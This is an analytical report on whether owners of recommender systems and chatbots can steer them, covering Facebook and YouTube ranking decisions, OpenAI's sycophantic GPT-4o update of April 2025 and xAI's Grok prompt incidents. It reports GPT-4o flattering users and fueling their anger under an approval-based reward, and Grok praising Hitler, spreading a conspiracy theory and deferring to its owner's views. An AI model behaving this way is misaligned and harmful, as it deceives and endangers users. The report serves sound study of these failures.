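The other warning was about the influence of very active users. Someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts affected the ranking more than someone who did so with 15, and the most active accounts were far more partisan than average. In 2017 a team under Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system, proposed "Sparing Sharing," which would have reduced the spread of posts that such accounts disproportionately favored. According to *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020), Zuckerberg agreed to introduce it at a fifth of the proposed strength and asked the staff not to bring him anything like it again.

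Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, objected that the proposal would be unfair to people and publishers with enthusiastic followers, and executives worried that changes of this kind would hit American conservatives hardest. Haugen's explanation, that Facebook chose profit over safety, does not fit these objections especially well. Kaplan said he was checking whether proposals would work and whether they would have unintended consequences. Facebook has denied withholding feed changes because of their effect on any one party, but Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin say internal documents contradict this. Whichever account is right, the people who decided what the feed should do knew their options.

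### YouTube's clicks and watch time

YouTube found a similar mistake in its own ranking and changed the target within about a year. In early 2011 its engineers applied machine learning to recommendations, with the goal of maximizing clicks. Views surged, and the team considered this a success until it studied how people were behaving, according to Business Insider. YouTube gives the example of someone looking for a Wimbledon match, who might click on one misleading video after another before finding any tennis.

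In March 2012 YouTube began to favor videos that increased the time people spent watching, knowing it was giving up clicks. Cristos Goodrow, who ran search and recommendations, remembered the switch as a scary moment, BusinessWorld reports. Views immediately fell by 20%.

When YouTube explained the change to video makers in 2012, it compared its audience with television's and said that longer viewing would create more opportunities for revenue. Viewing time rose immediately. YouTube had accepted a drop in a measure it no longer trusted in order to raise one closer to its business goals, whereas Stepanov was asking Zuckerberg to give up some of the interaction that Facebook still wanted.

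Watch time was also flawed, since people can spend hours on a video that misleads them. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was working on a measure of "quality watch time" that might help make up for its earlier failures to limit toxic content, but had not decided how the measure would work.

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting phony miracle cures. It expected the change to affect less than 1% of videos. Outside evaluators rated videos, and the company trained software to apply their judgments to the rest. By December it had made more than 30 changes and reported an average drop of 70% in US watch time from recommendations of such videos, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Says Watch-Time On ‘Borderline’ Content By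 Non-Subscribers Has Dropped 70%*. The policy covered every YouTube market by March 2021.

The 70% figure comes from YouTube, which also defines what counts as borderline. It covers only viewing that came from recommendations of channels the viewer did not subscribe to. If those recommendations had supplied, for example, 40% of all borderline viewing, a 70% cut would reduce the total by 28%, assuming people did not find the videos some other way. Still, a drop of that size within a year suggests that YouTube could change what it recommended once it decided to.

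Why YouTube waited until 2019 is less clear. In 2011 it had built software to keep racy and violent videos out of recommendations, and in 2015 it had demoted sensational tabloid videos, which raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. YouTube cites research which found that its recommendations do not lead viewers toward extreme content. It also says that borderline videos lose it money because advertisers avoid them. If that is true, profit is a poor explanation for the delay. The company says that misinformation changes quickly and that people often disagree about what counts, which would make it harder to detect than nudity. YouTube may also not have treated the problem as urgent. Without internal records, outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

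### The ranking fault of 2021–22

Facebook limits the spread of many posts by lowering their ranking score, a practice it calls demotion or downranking. In October 2021 its engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. Posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged were getting more distribution instead of less. According to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), which drew on an internal report, the engineers could not find the cause, and the surge faded after a few weeks and then returned several times. They fixed the fault on March 11, 2022. The fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect for its first two years.

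Views of the repeat offenders' posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The internal report also estimated that the fault could have affected up to half of all News Feed views, which does not mean that half of what people saw was harmful. The system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

Meta confirmed the fault and said it had caused small, temporary increases in internal metrics on five occasions. TechHQ reports that Meta's spokesman said The Verge had "vastly overstated" the matter and that very few posts are eligible for demotion. He gave no data, an omission Carpenter (2022) complained about in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*. The Verge's account and Meta's could both be accurate. If the flagged accounts normally received 0.1% of all views, a 30% increase would bring them to 0.13%, which is a serious failure of the demotion system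 but a small change in what most people see.

Demotion had failed before for a different reason. Facebook halved the scores of some bad posts, which was enough to demote an average post with a score of a few hundred. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion, so those posts stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

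Nobody at Facebook seems to have wanted either result. The 2021 fault undermined a system that the company had promoted for years as its answer to harmful posts, and engineers spent months looking for the cause. That fault is the clearest case in this record of an owner that could not do what it was trying to do.

### Could the owners steer?

The cases divide as follows.

| Case | Category | Grounds |
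|---|---|---|
| Political effects of Facebook's 2018 change | Not foreseen at launch; then detected but not fixed | Signs of harm in 2018, partial repair in 2020, wider repair for politics in 2022 |
| Extra weight for angry reactions | Foreseen but overruled | Early staff warning; the company dropped a planned cut in 2019 |
| Influence of very active users | Foreseen but overruled | Zuckerberg cut the strength of the remedy by 80% |
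| YouTube's pursuit of clicks | Not foreseen | The team changed the target after about a year |
| Borderline videos on YouTube | Detected but not fixed until 2019 | Earlier demotions of similar content; reason for the delay unknown |
| Facebook's ranking fault | Not foreseen; then detected but not fixed for months | Engineers could not find the cause |

The claim that recommender owners could not steer their systems is most convincing as a claim about what they could foresee. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told the Journal that the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the 2018 change might backfire. Facebook predicted how the change would affect publishers' traffic and expected some people to bait others into commenting, but it doesn't appear to have predicted that political parties would change their tone.

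The claim is much weaker when applied to correction. In April 2018 Facebook found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September it had changed the balance of MSI and video in 11 countries. It was far slower to act on the complaints about politics, although by 2020 it had a fix that worked in tests. Some of this difference has an innocent explanation, since a company can count its users every day but has no such count of political hostility. That is a weaker excuse for the delay after the tests.

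Even so, willingness to act was not always enough. In late 2021, tired of accusations of bias and censorship, Zuckerberg and Meta's board chose the most drastic of several options for reducing politics in the feed, telling the company to demote sensitive subjects as much as possible. The Wall Street Journal later reported that views of high-quality news publishers fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, charitable donations through Facebook fell, users did not like the result, and the company backed off. Its leaders had wanted the change and were willing to make sacrifices for it, but the side effects still surprised them.

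Some of the refusals also rested on poor predictions. Zuckerberg feared that a broader repair would reduce engagement, and he may have been right, but Facebook measured no loss when it cut the weight of angry reactions. Managers who overestimate the loss from a remedy may reject it even if they would have accepted the actual loss. The "overruled" cases therefore reflect how well owners understood their systems as well as what they valued, and are not pure evidence of bad will.

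The evidence for the broader fix was also incomplete. Facebook's tests of the civic and health change measured the spread of false content, not whether parties became less negative. They could hardly have measured that, because the Polish party would have needed time to notice that attacks no longer worked and to start writing differently. Zuckerberg turned down a fix that had good evidence of reducing misinformation but very little evidence, either way, about its effect on the tone of politics.

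## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew a faulty version of GPT-4o, the model then running in ChatGPT, about five days after it began the release, whereas Facebook took years to repair its political ranking. The main evidence about the episode is OpenAI's own explanation, although reporters and lawsuits later provided more.

### From release to rollback

According to OpenAI's timeline, the company began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. It made no announcement because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and it later admitted that it had put too little information in its release notes. Over the next two days, staff watched usage, internal signals and user feedback. By April 27, they could see that the model wasn't behaving as they had intended.

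Late that night, OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began moving users back to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short explanation published that week, OpenAI described the update as an attempt to make the model's personality more intuitive and attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. In a more detailed account on May 2, OpenAI reported that the model had also validated users' doubts and fueled their anger, which is more serious than excessive praise. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

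About five days passed between the first users receiving the update and the last users losing it. OpenAI took three days to recognize the fault and two to remove it. By this count, Lambert's figure of three and a half days for the whole episode is a little low.

### What changed in training

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to a model separately, then combines them and tests the result. The April update included new ways of using feedback, changes to memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company had reason to think this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with an answer, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check."

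OpenAI did not explain what the primary signal measures or how much weight each signal had. An invented example shows how the balance could tip. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If approval carries a share w of the total weight, the combined scores are:

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.3w = 0.8 − 0.5w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.8w = 0.6 + 0.2w

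The flattering answer scores higher when 0.7w > 0.2, that is, when approval carries more than 2/7 (about 29%) of the weight. The honest answer scores 0.70 to the flattering answer's 0.64 when approval's weight is 20%, but 0.60 to 0.68 when it is 40%.

A developer could cross this line without changing the primary signal's weight. If that signal has a weight of 1 and the developer adds approval with a weight of 0.4, approval already has 0.4/1.4, or exactly 2/7, of the total. In the same example, changes that pass their tests individually can fail together. Suppose each of three changes favors flattery as much as adding 10 percentage points to approval's share of the weight. The honest answer wins by 0.75 to 0.62 with any one of them, but the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.65 with all three.

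Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict whether users would give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and used its predictions as the reward. This model would have learned from single answers that users had rated, whereas a standard reward model learns from pairs of answers. He thinks ChatGPT was probably optimized too far against these predictions, so that it gave answers that scored well but were not better. He also wonders who regularly presses thumbs-up. People press thumbs-down out of frustration, but he is not surprised that thumbs-up is associated with answers that bait users into engaging. OpenAI has not confirmed his account.

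Memory is a less certain cause. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI's stored tests covered subjects such as math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results were generally good, and they may have been accurate. Lambert raises the possibility that the new version was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only in personal reflection and debate. If a model improves by 2 points on 95% of requests and gets 20 points worse on the other 5%, its average score still rises by 0.9 points.

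OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model reflects users' views or manner, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly measured whether a model would help malicious users. They were poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, which can harm users who have no bad intent, for example by encouraging them in a rash decision.

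The A/B test had a different weakness. It measured thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just used to train the model, along with preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. A model trained to earn approval should get more of it from a random group of users, whether it has become more helpful or more flattering. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the same misleading result.

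The expert testers were the only check that used a different kind of evidence, and OpenAI overruled their misgivings. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not told the testers to look for it, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company later said that trusting the users' ratings had been the wrong decision. Lambert thinks researchers and engineers are strongly inclined to believe what they can measure. He also says that many people at leading laboratories use carefully written prompts or special versions of models, so they may not see what an average user sees. If he is right, giving a new version to ordinary volunteers would help more than giving staff more time with it.

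The update is therefore weak evidence that developers can't anticipate what training will do. OpenAI had not predicted this particular effect, but it knew that GPT-4o might be sycophantic, and it added a reward that made sycophancy more likely without testing for it. Researchers had been writing about the problem for years, including in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues that Lambert calls seminal.

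### How far this resembles a feed

Rewarding thumbs-ups, like ranking posts by engagement, uses immediate reactions as a stand-in for what is good for users. A thumbs-up for flattery counts the same as one for good advice, much as hostile and friendly comments counted the same on Facebook. In both cases, the new version then did well on measures close to those its company had built it to raise. Lambert writes that OpenAI is rediscovering problems that other technology companies had as they grew.

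A thumbs-up normally means that the user liked the answer, whereas a person may comment on a post because it made them furious. A feed that counts comments can therefore end up promoting things its users dislike. Thumbs-up ratings fail as a measure when people like answers that are untrue or bad for them, and asking users whether they are satisfied would not reveal the mistake. Approval was also only one of OpenAI's signals, alongside others for correctness and safety, while Facebook had made social interaction the center of its ranking.

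A more important difference is when the harm appears. Publishers and political parties needed months to adapt to Facebook's 2018 formula, so a short test could not have shown the harm they would do. With a chatbot, the comparable adaptation happens before launch, during training, when the model tries out answers and the high-scoring kinds become more common. The GPT-4o update was therefore already sycophantic when OpenAI's testers opened it, and they could have found the fault by asking for an opinion on a bad plan. OpenAI had a better chance of catching its mistake than Facebook did.

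### How approval becomes flattery

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model more sycophantic. Developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to write answers that score well. If the people comparing answers tend to favor those that accept a false premise, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly. The paper proves that training the language model on these scores increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers the model could already give. A reward model that scores most answers sensibly can therefore still produce flattery if the few answers it scores highest are unusually flattering.

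*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Meta, examined how strongly people prefer agreement, using three datasets in which people had chosen between chatbot answers. The researchers counted agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim called for correction or doubt. A language model graded the answers on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its judgments about whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of human raters in 92% of the 299 cases the researchers checked.

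The measure for each dataset was the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | Overall gap | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6% | +23.4% |
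| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the claim that people generally reward flattery. Their results are less reassuring about OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ChatGPT's users rate answers to their own questions, and the most similar dataset is Chatbot Arena, where preferred answers leaned clearly toward agreement even when a moral claim was invalid.

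This fits researcher John Schulman's suggestion, quoted by Lambert, that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. It is not a clean test of his idea, because the three datasets also differ in their questions and annotator instructions.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested a language model as the judge. They started with 3,602 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, and picked 20 because they seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. A model then wrote grading instructions for each. Nobody had mentioned sycophancy to it, but its instructions for social harmony told the judge to reward answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong.

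The team trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, under instructions that emphasized either each value or its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of tests and the second in 36.93%, a difference of 2.95 percentage points, up from 0.34 after ten steps. Twenty randomly chosen values had mixed effects, so the experiment shows that a well-meant instruction can cause sycophancy, but not how often it does.

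Part of the reason small biases grow lies in the training method, GRPO, which has the model write several answers to each prompt and scores each one relative to the others:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

In the invented example, with three changes combined, the flattering answer scored 0.66 and the honest one 0.65. The average is 0.655 and the standard deviation 0.005, so the flattering answer gets an advantage of +1 and the honest one −1. They would get the same advantages if they had scored 0.9 and 0.2. OpenAI did not name the algorithm it used in its account, but under this one, a tiny but consistent preference for flattery trains the model toward flattery as strongly as a large one.

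The largest effect in the study came from information about the user, which matters because the April update also changed how ChatGPT used memory. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's question. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model. The average increase was 6.97 percentage points, and the range was from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The total increase was only 2.42 points when about 32,000 tokens of unrelated technical conversation separated the profile from the question. Real memories may be sparser and less accurate than these profiles, so the figures do not show how often ChatGPT's memory misleads users.

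Human approval can't be the only source of sycophancy either. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from pre-training to release, on multiple-choice questions. Every pre-trained model already shifted toward an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But when a user objected without giving a reason, the pre-trained models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained model abandoned its answer more often than the pre-trained model it came from.

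Better feedback data might therefore make a model less likely to give in to objections without changing its older tendency to defer to suggestions. Pre-training is still a poor explanation for the sycophancy of April 2025, because OpenAI updated GPT-4o through new post-training.

### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI's two explanations contained many promises. Some are easier to check than others.

| Promise | What OpenAI has published since |
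|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Scores for GPT-5 in August 2025; none in the safety, health and hallucination chapters of the GPT-5.5 report |
| Block launches over personality, deception or unreliability, even if the metrics look good | Test results, which do not show how managers weighed them |
| Give more weight to expert testers' impressions | The same difficulty |
| Let volunteers try some versions early | Nearly 200 early-access partners tried GPT-5.5, though partners may not resemble ordinary users |
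| Announce even subtle updates and explain their limitations | Separate safety reports for several updates in 2026 |
| Give more weight to long-term satisfaction | No measure of it in the GPT-5 report's section on sycophancy |

OpenAI's promise about announcements has the clearest public record. In April 2025, the company treated a change to its main chatbot as too minor to announce. It has since published *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, a safety report for a revision of an existing model, and *Deployment safety* lists further reports for updates in October 2026.

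OpenAI continued to use users' reactions in training after the April update. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, describes a router that selects which version of GPT-5 answers each message. The router is trained partly on which answers users prefer and when they switch models. Because it chooses among systems and does not write the answers, its training resembles a recommender's more than the April update did.

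### Measurements since the rollback

When training GPT-5, OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, explaining that editing a system prompt has a more limited effect than post-training. On stored conversations resembling real use, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

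The stored test had shown a 64% reduction for the same model, so it predicted the result with real users well. That is a large improvement on April. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on the kind of score it was now reporting. If OpenAI's graders miss subtle flattery, training would not remove it and the tests would not detect it. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the fast model was less sycophantic than GPT-4o but thought it still wasn't great.

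OpenAI's later tests focus on users in distress. In October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses in such conversations by 65% to 80%. Progress was uneven, since OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 scored lower than its successor, GPT-5.2, on tests of mental health and emotional reliance.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which simulated users deliberately pressure the model over long conversations and react to its replies. The test can expose faults that build up over many messages, but it counts violations of OpenAI's policies, and a model can flatter someone without violating them.

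Other developers use their own scales. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic's automated audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average sycophancy score of 1.60 and Opus 5 a score of 1.77, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Each average came from about 4,000 investigations. Both scores are close to the best possible, but they aren't comparable with OpenAI's 0.052.

Researchers outside these companies have generally found more sycophancy, partly because they looked for different things. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and seven other models on requests for personal advice. The models gave emotional validation in 76% of their answers, compared with 22% of answers written by people. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly,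 using only posts where the most popular reply had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster in 42% of these cases, with a range from 18% to 65% across models.

Developers' results had diverged widely by 2026. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, and found that rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% when the models had no user profile. Some Claude models were near zero. The researchers designed their prompts to invite agreement, so the highest rate does not mean that a chatbot flatters its users half the time. But a range this wide makes it hard to argue that current training methods inevitably produce sycophancy.

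Results also depend on the test. Cheng and colleagues found Gemini 1.5 Flash the least sycophantic of their eight models, while an earlier study of factual questions had ranked it as the most sycophantic. Even a test that simply counts how often a model changes its answer can mislead. Yao and colleagues separate the gap, which is how strongly a model favors its own answer over the suggested one, from the push, which is how much the suggestion reduces that gap:

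gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

A model adopts the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose two models start with gaps of 1 and 3, and a user's suggestion pushes both by 2. The first changes its answer and the second does not, although the user influenced them equally. Post-training tends to make models more certain of their answers, so a newer model may seem more independent only because it is more confident.

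Training can reduce some of the remaining sycophancy. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models flatter partly because training considers only the user. Thumbs ratings have the same problem, because only the user gives them. In the paper's method, a model lists the people its advice could affect, predicts which answers each of them would reject, and learns to prefer answers that none of them would reject. In small open models, this reduced how often the model sided with the user in conflicts where the crowd had judged the user to be wrong, from 75.0% to 34.1%.

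GPT-4o remained in use long after the rollback. OpenAI withdrew it when GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, soon brought it back, and removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. According to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026), it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. OpenAI had removed the April update within days, but it continued to offer GPT-4o for about six months after releasing GPT-5, which was less sycophantic in OpenAI's own tests.

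## Grok's prompt changes and the question of who was steering

OpenAI's sycophancy update changed the model itself, so the company had to restore an older version. The best-known failures of xAI's chatbot, Grok, came mostly from changes to its instructions, which take minutes to edit. They are also harder to classify as steering failures, because Elon Musk, who owns xAI, has said publicly how he wants Grok to answer, and some of the worst incidents happened while the company was moving it in that direction.

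Grok works as a private chatbot and also as a public account on X, @grok, which replies when someone tags it under a post.

### February 2025: two instructions in one week

xAI had just released Grok 3 when users found that it named Donald Trump if they asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty. The company added an instruction not to comment on death penalty cases and promised a permanent fix once it found the cause, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). With a little prodding, users still got the answer xAI was trying to remove, reports 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a documentary by a nonprofit that gives career advice.

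Two days later xAI added another instruction, telling Grok to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Grok had been naming Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* credits the discovery to an X user called Wyatt Walls, who posted screenshots. xAI removed the instruction within about a day. According to Fortune (2025), co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that a former OpenAI employee had made the change without asking anyone and that Musk was not involved. xAI also reportedly missed the change in a review before a larger update. If so, xAI was already reviewing prompt edits in February.

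By April, both Grok 2 and Grok 3 had started declining to say who spread the most misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had stayed the same. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that the company may have been using other controls, such as further training. When someone asked for more openness about these, Babuschkin replied, "Good point." The change may also have a more innocent explanation, since Grok draws on live searches, and two months of public argument about the question would have changed the results. Either way, Grok's answers ended up close to what the deleted instruction was meant to produce.

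### May 2025: the "unauthorized modification"

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the @grok account's prompt. For several hours, the account brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies to posts about a wrestling match, a baseball player's salary and the renaming of HBO's streaming service.

xAI's statement of May 16 said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of company policy, and that whoever made it had circumvented the review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the people involved. Nor did it explain how an unauthorized person had such access, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

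The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to add checks so that no employee could change a prompt without review. It also promised to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and catch what automated systems missed.

heise online found mostly technical instructions in the prompts xAI then published, and no sign of an attempt to influence content. But they also told the @grok account that it was "extremely skeptical" and did not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media, as *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a report from The Verge, pointed out. An instruction like this can change political answers without mentioning politics.

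### July 2025: sixteen hours, and the weekend before

In June Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it wrote that right-wing violence in America tends to be more deadly. Ha (2025) reports in *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'* that Musk said xAI would retrain the chatbot and then asked X users for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true. On July 4 he announced that Grok had improved significantly.

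That weekend xAI added two instructions to the public prompt. Grok was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Also that weekend, @grok wrote that Jewish executives dominated Hollywood's major studios and that critics linked this to progressive ideology in films. In June, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic, according to eWeek.

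A much worse incident followed on July 8, when the account praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler," and wrote violent sexual fantasies about a real X user. xAI later explained that at about 11 p.m. Pacific on July 7 it had updated code "upstream" of the account, meaning code that runs before the language model receives its text. The update added old instructions to the prompt. xAI switched off the account's replies at 3:13 p.m. on July 8, about 16 hours after the update.

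In the statement, reposted in full on the Dutch page *Groks instructies*, xAI blamed three lines in Grok's instructions: that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, that it should reflect the tone and context of the post, and that it should reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI says it found these lines through ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the bad answers stopped. It published no results from these tests.

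Two facts support this account. Some of the old instructions repeat the "extremely skeptical" passage that xAI had published in May, so they look like an earlier prompt. The private version of Grok seemed unaffected, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *No, Grok, No*, and a fault in the trained model would probably have shown up in both versions.

But the account can't explain the posts about Jewish executives, which came before the faulty code went live. It also leaves out a change to the public prompt two days earlier, which reportedly removed warnings about X posts and web search results. Without those warnings, Grok would be more likely to repeat extremist posts once xAI's old instructions told it to match their tone.

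xAI's explanation stresses that Grok echoed what users had written. In one widely shared exchange described by 80,000 Hours, though, a troll account had posted something cruel about white children, and Grok itself added the antisemitic remark about the poster's surname. The instruction to be engaging might account for this, but imitation alone does not.

The company's explanations also changed. In its first statement, quoted by Bloomberg Government in *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), the company talked about updating the model where training could be improved. Musk then said Grok had been too compliant with users, and by the end of the week the company was saying that the underlying model had nothing to do with the posts. Companies often revise their first guesses during an investigation, so these changes are weak evidence of dishonesty.

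Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget that a change in training was more likely than a prompt to have caused Grok's behavior (*How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*). Mowshowitz also doubted that one sentence could have caused it. Both were responding to the line about politically incorrect claims in Grok's public prompt. xAI had not yet disclosed the appended instructions, so their doubts apply less directly to its final explanation.

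### Why one sentence can affect every answer

For each word that @grok writes, its language model makes an estimate of roughly this form:

P(next word | system prompt, thread on X, search results, words already written)

A language model conditions every word it writes on everything in its context, so a sentence about South Africa in the prompt is still there when someone asks about baseball. Post-training teaches the model to use instructions only where they are relevant, but this is a learned tendency and can fail.

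An instruction also carries associations from the text a model learned from. In that text, people who boast of offending the politically correct tend to hold certain other opinions, and the model may produce those too. Goedecke, a software engineer, argues that prompts move a model between whole personalities, some of them so common in the training data that it adopts them easily. His example is a reply about Jeffrey Epstein in which Grok wrote as if it were Musk: "I visited Epstein's NYC home once briefly." Goedecke guessed that xAI had told Grok to respond as Musk would. If he was right, an instruction meant to change Grok's politics may also have changed who it claimed to be.

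Grok's own words then become part of the text it continues. Mowshowitz describes how a model that has written one ugly insinuation then predicts what kind of writer would have written it. On X this can also happen across conversations, because Grok searches posts that include screenshots of its earlier replies. xAI confirmed one such case after releasing Grok 4 on July 9. When users asked the new model its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" joke.

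Grok 4 also searched for Musk's opinions before answering some controversial questions. Simon Willison reproduced this on his first attempt and described it in *Grok* (2025). When he asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, the model looked up Musk's posts and answered "Israel." The visible prompt didn't mention Musk. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran ordinary searches and wrote a long comparison. He thinks the behavior was probably unintended, and that when asked for its own view, the model connected itself to xAI and xAI to its owner, Musk. Willison reported that xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15 and added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok.

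Grok deferred to Musk without any known instruction to do so, and his company told it to stop. This complicates the claim that Musk was steering the chatbot toward his own views.

### A fast control with few guards

Editing a prompt is much cheaper than retraining a model, but it doesn't change the model's weights. An X user known as Roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks that prompting against a model's training produces a model full of contradictions, and that lasting change requires thousands of carefully written examples.

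Because a prompt is easy to edit, it is also tempting to skip the tests. xAI says that it evaluates each new model before connecting it to @grok, then tests the connected system, including its prompt, on the range of people who use X. Yet in May one edit reached the public in the middle of the night despite a review process. The people approving a change to a few sentences don't see it as a new system, though it can alter answers as much as a new model would.

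Researchers have tried to detect such changes from outside. The 2025 paper *Don't Change My View* reports adding a bias toward a conservative Christian worldview to Grok 4's long public prompt and detecting the difference in the answers with a statistical audit. Outsiders might catch a secret edit this way. The test used only one hand-written change, however, so it doesn't show how subtle an edit the method could catch.

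### How far Musk got his way

The New York Times measured the effect of xAI's edits by putting 41 political questions to Grok through its programming interface under different past versions of its system prompt, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Grok's answer under the May 16 prompt didn't name either the left or the right as more violent since 2016, but under the July 6 prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

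By July 11, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half of the 41 questions, especially those about government and the economy. They had moved left on about a third, or roughly 14, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage that FlowingData quotes in *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). If Musk wanted Grok to be less "woke" in general, the edits had the opposite effect on about a third of the answers.

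Replaying old prompts gives better evidence than comparing old posts, which would also reflect different users and different news. But it tests only the prompts xAI published, and can't recreate hidden instructions or the search results from the time. A version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these prompts gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. That suggests the public version's slant came largely from the prompt, and so from editorial decisions.

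Musk sometimes got a particular Grok answer changed quickly. When a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilization, the answer was misinformation and disinformation, and Musk promised to "fix that by morning." The new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

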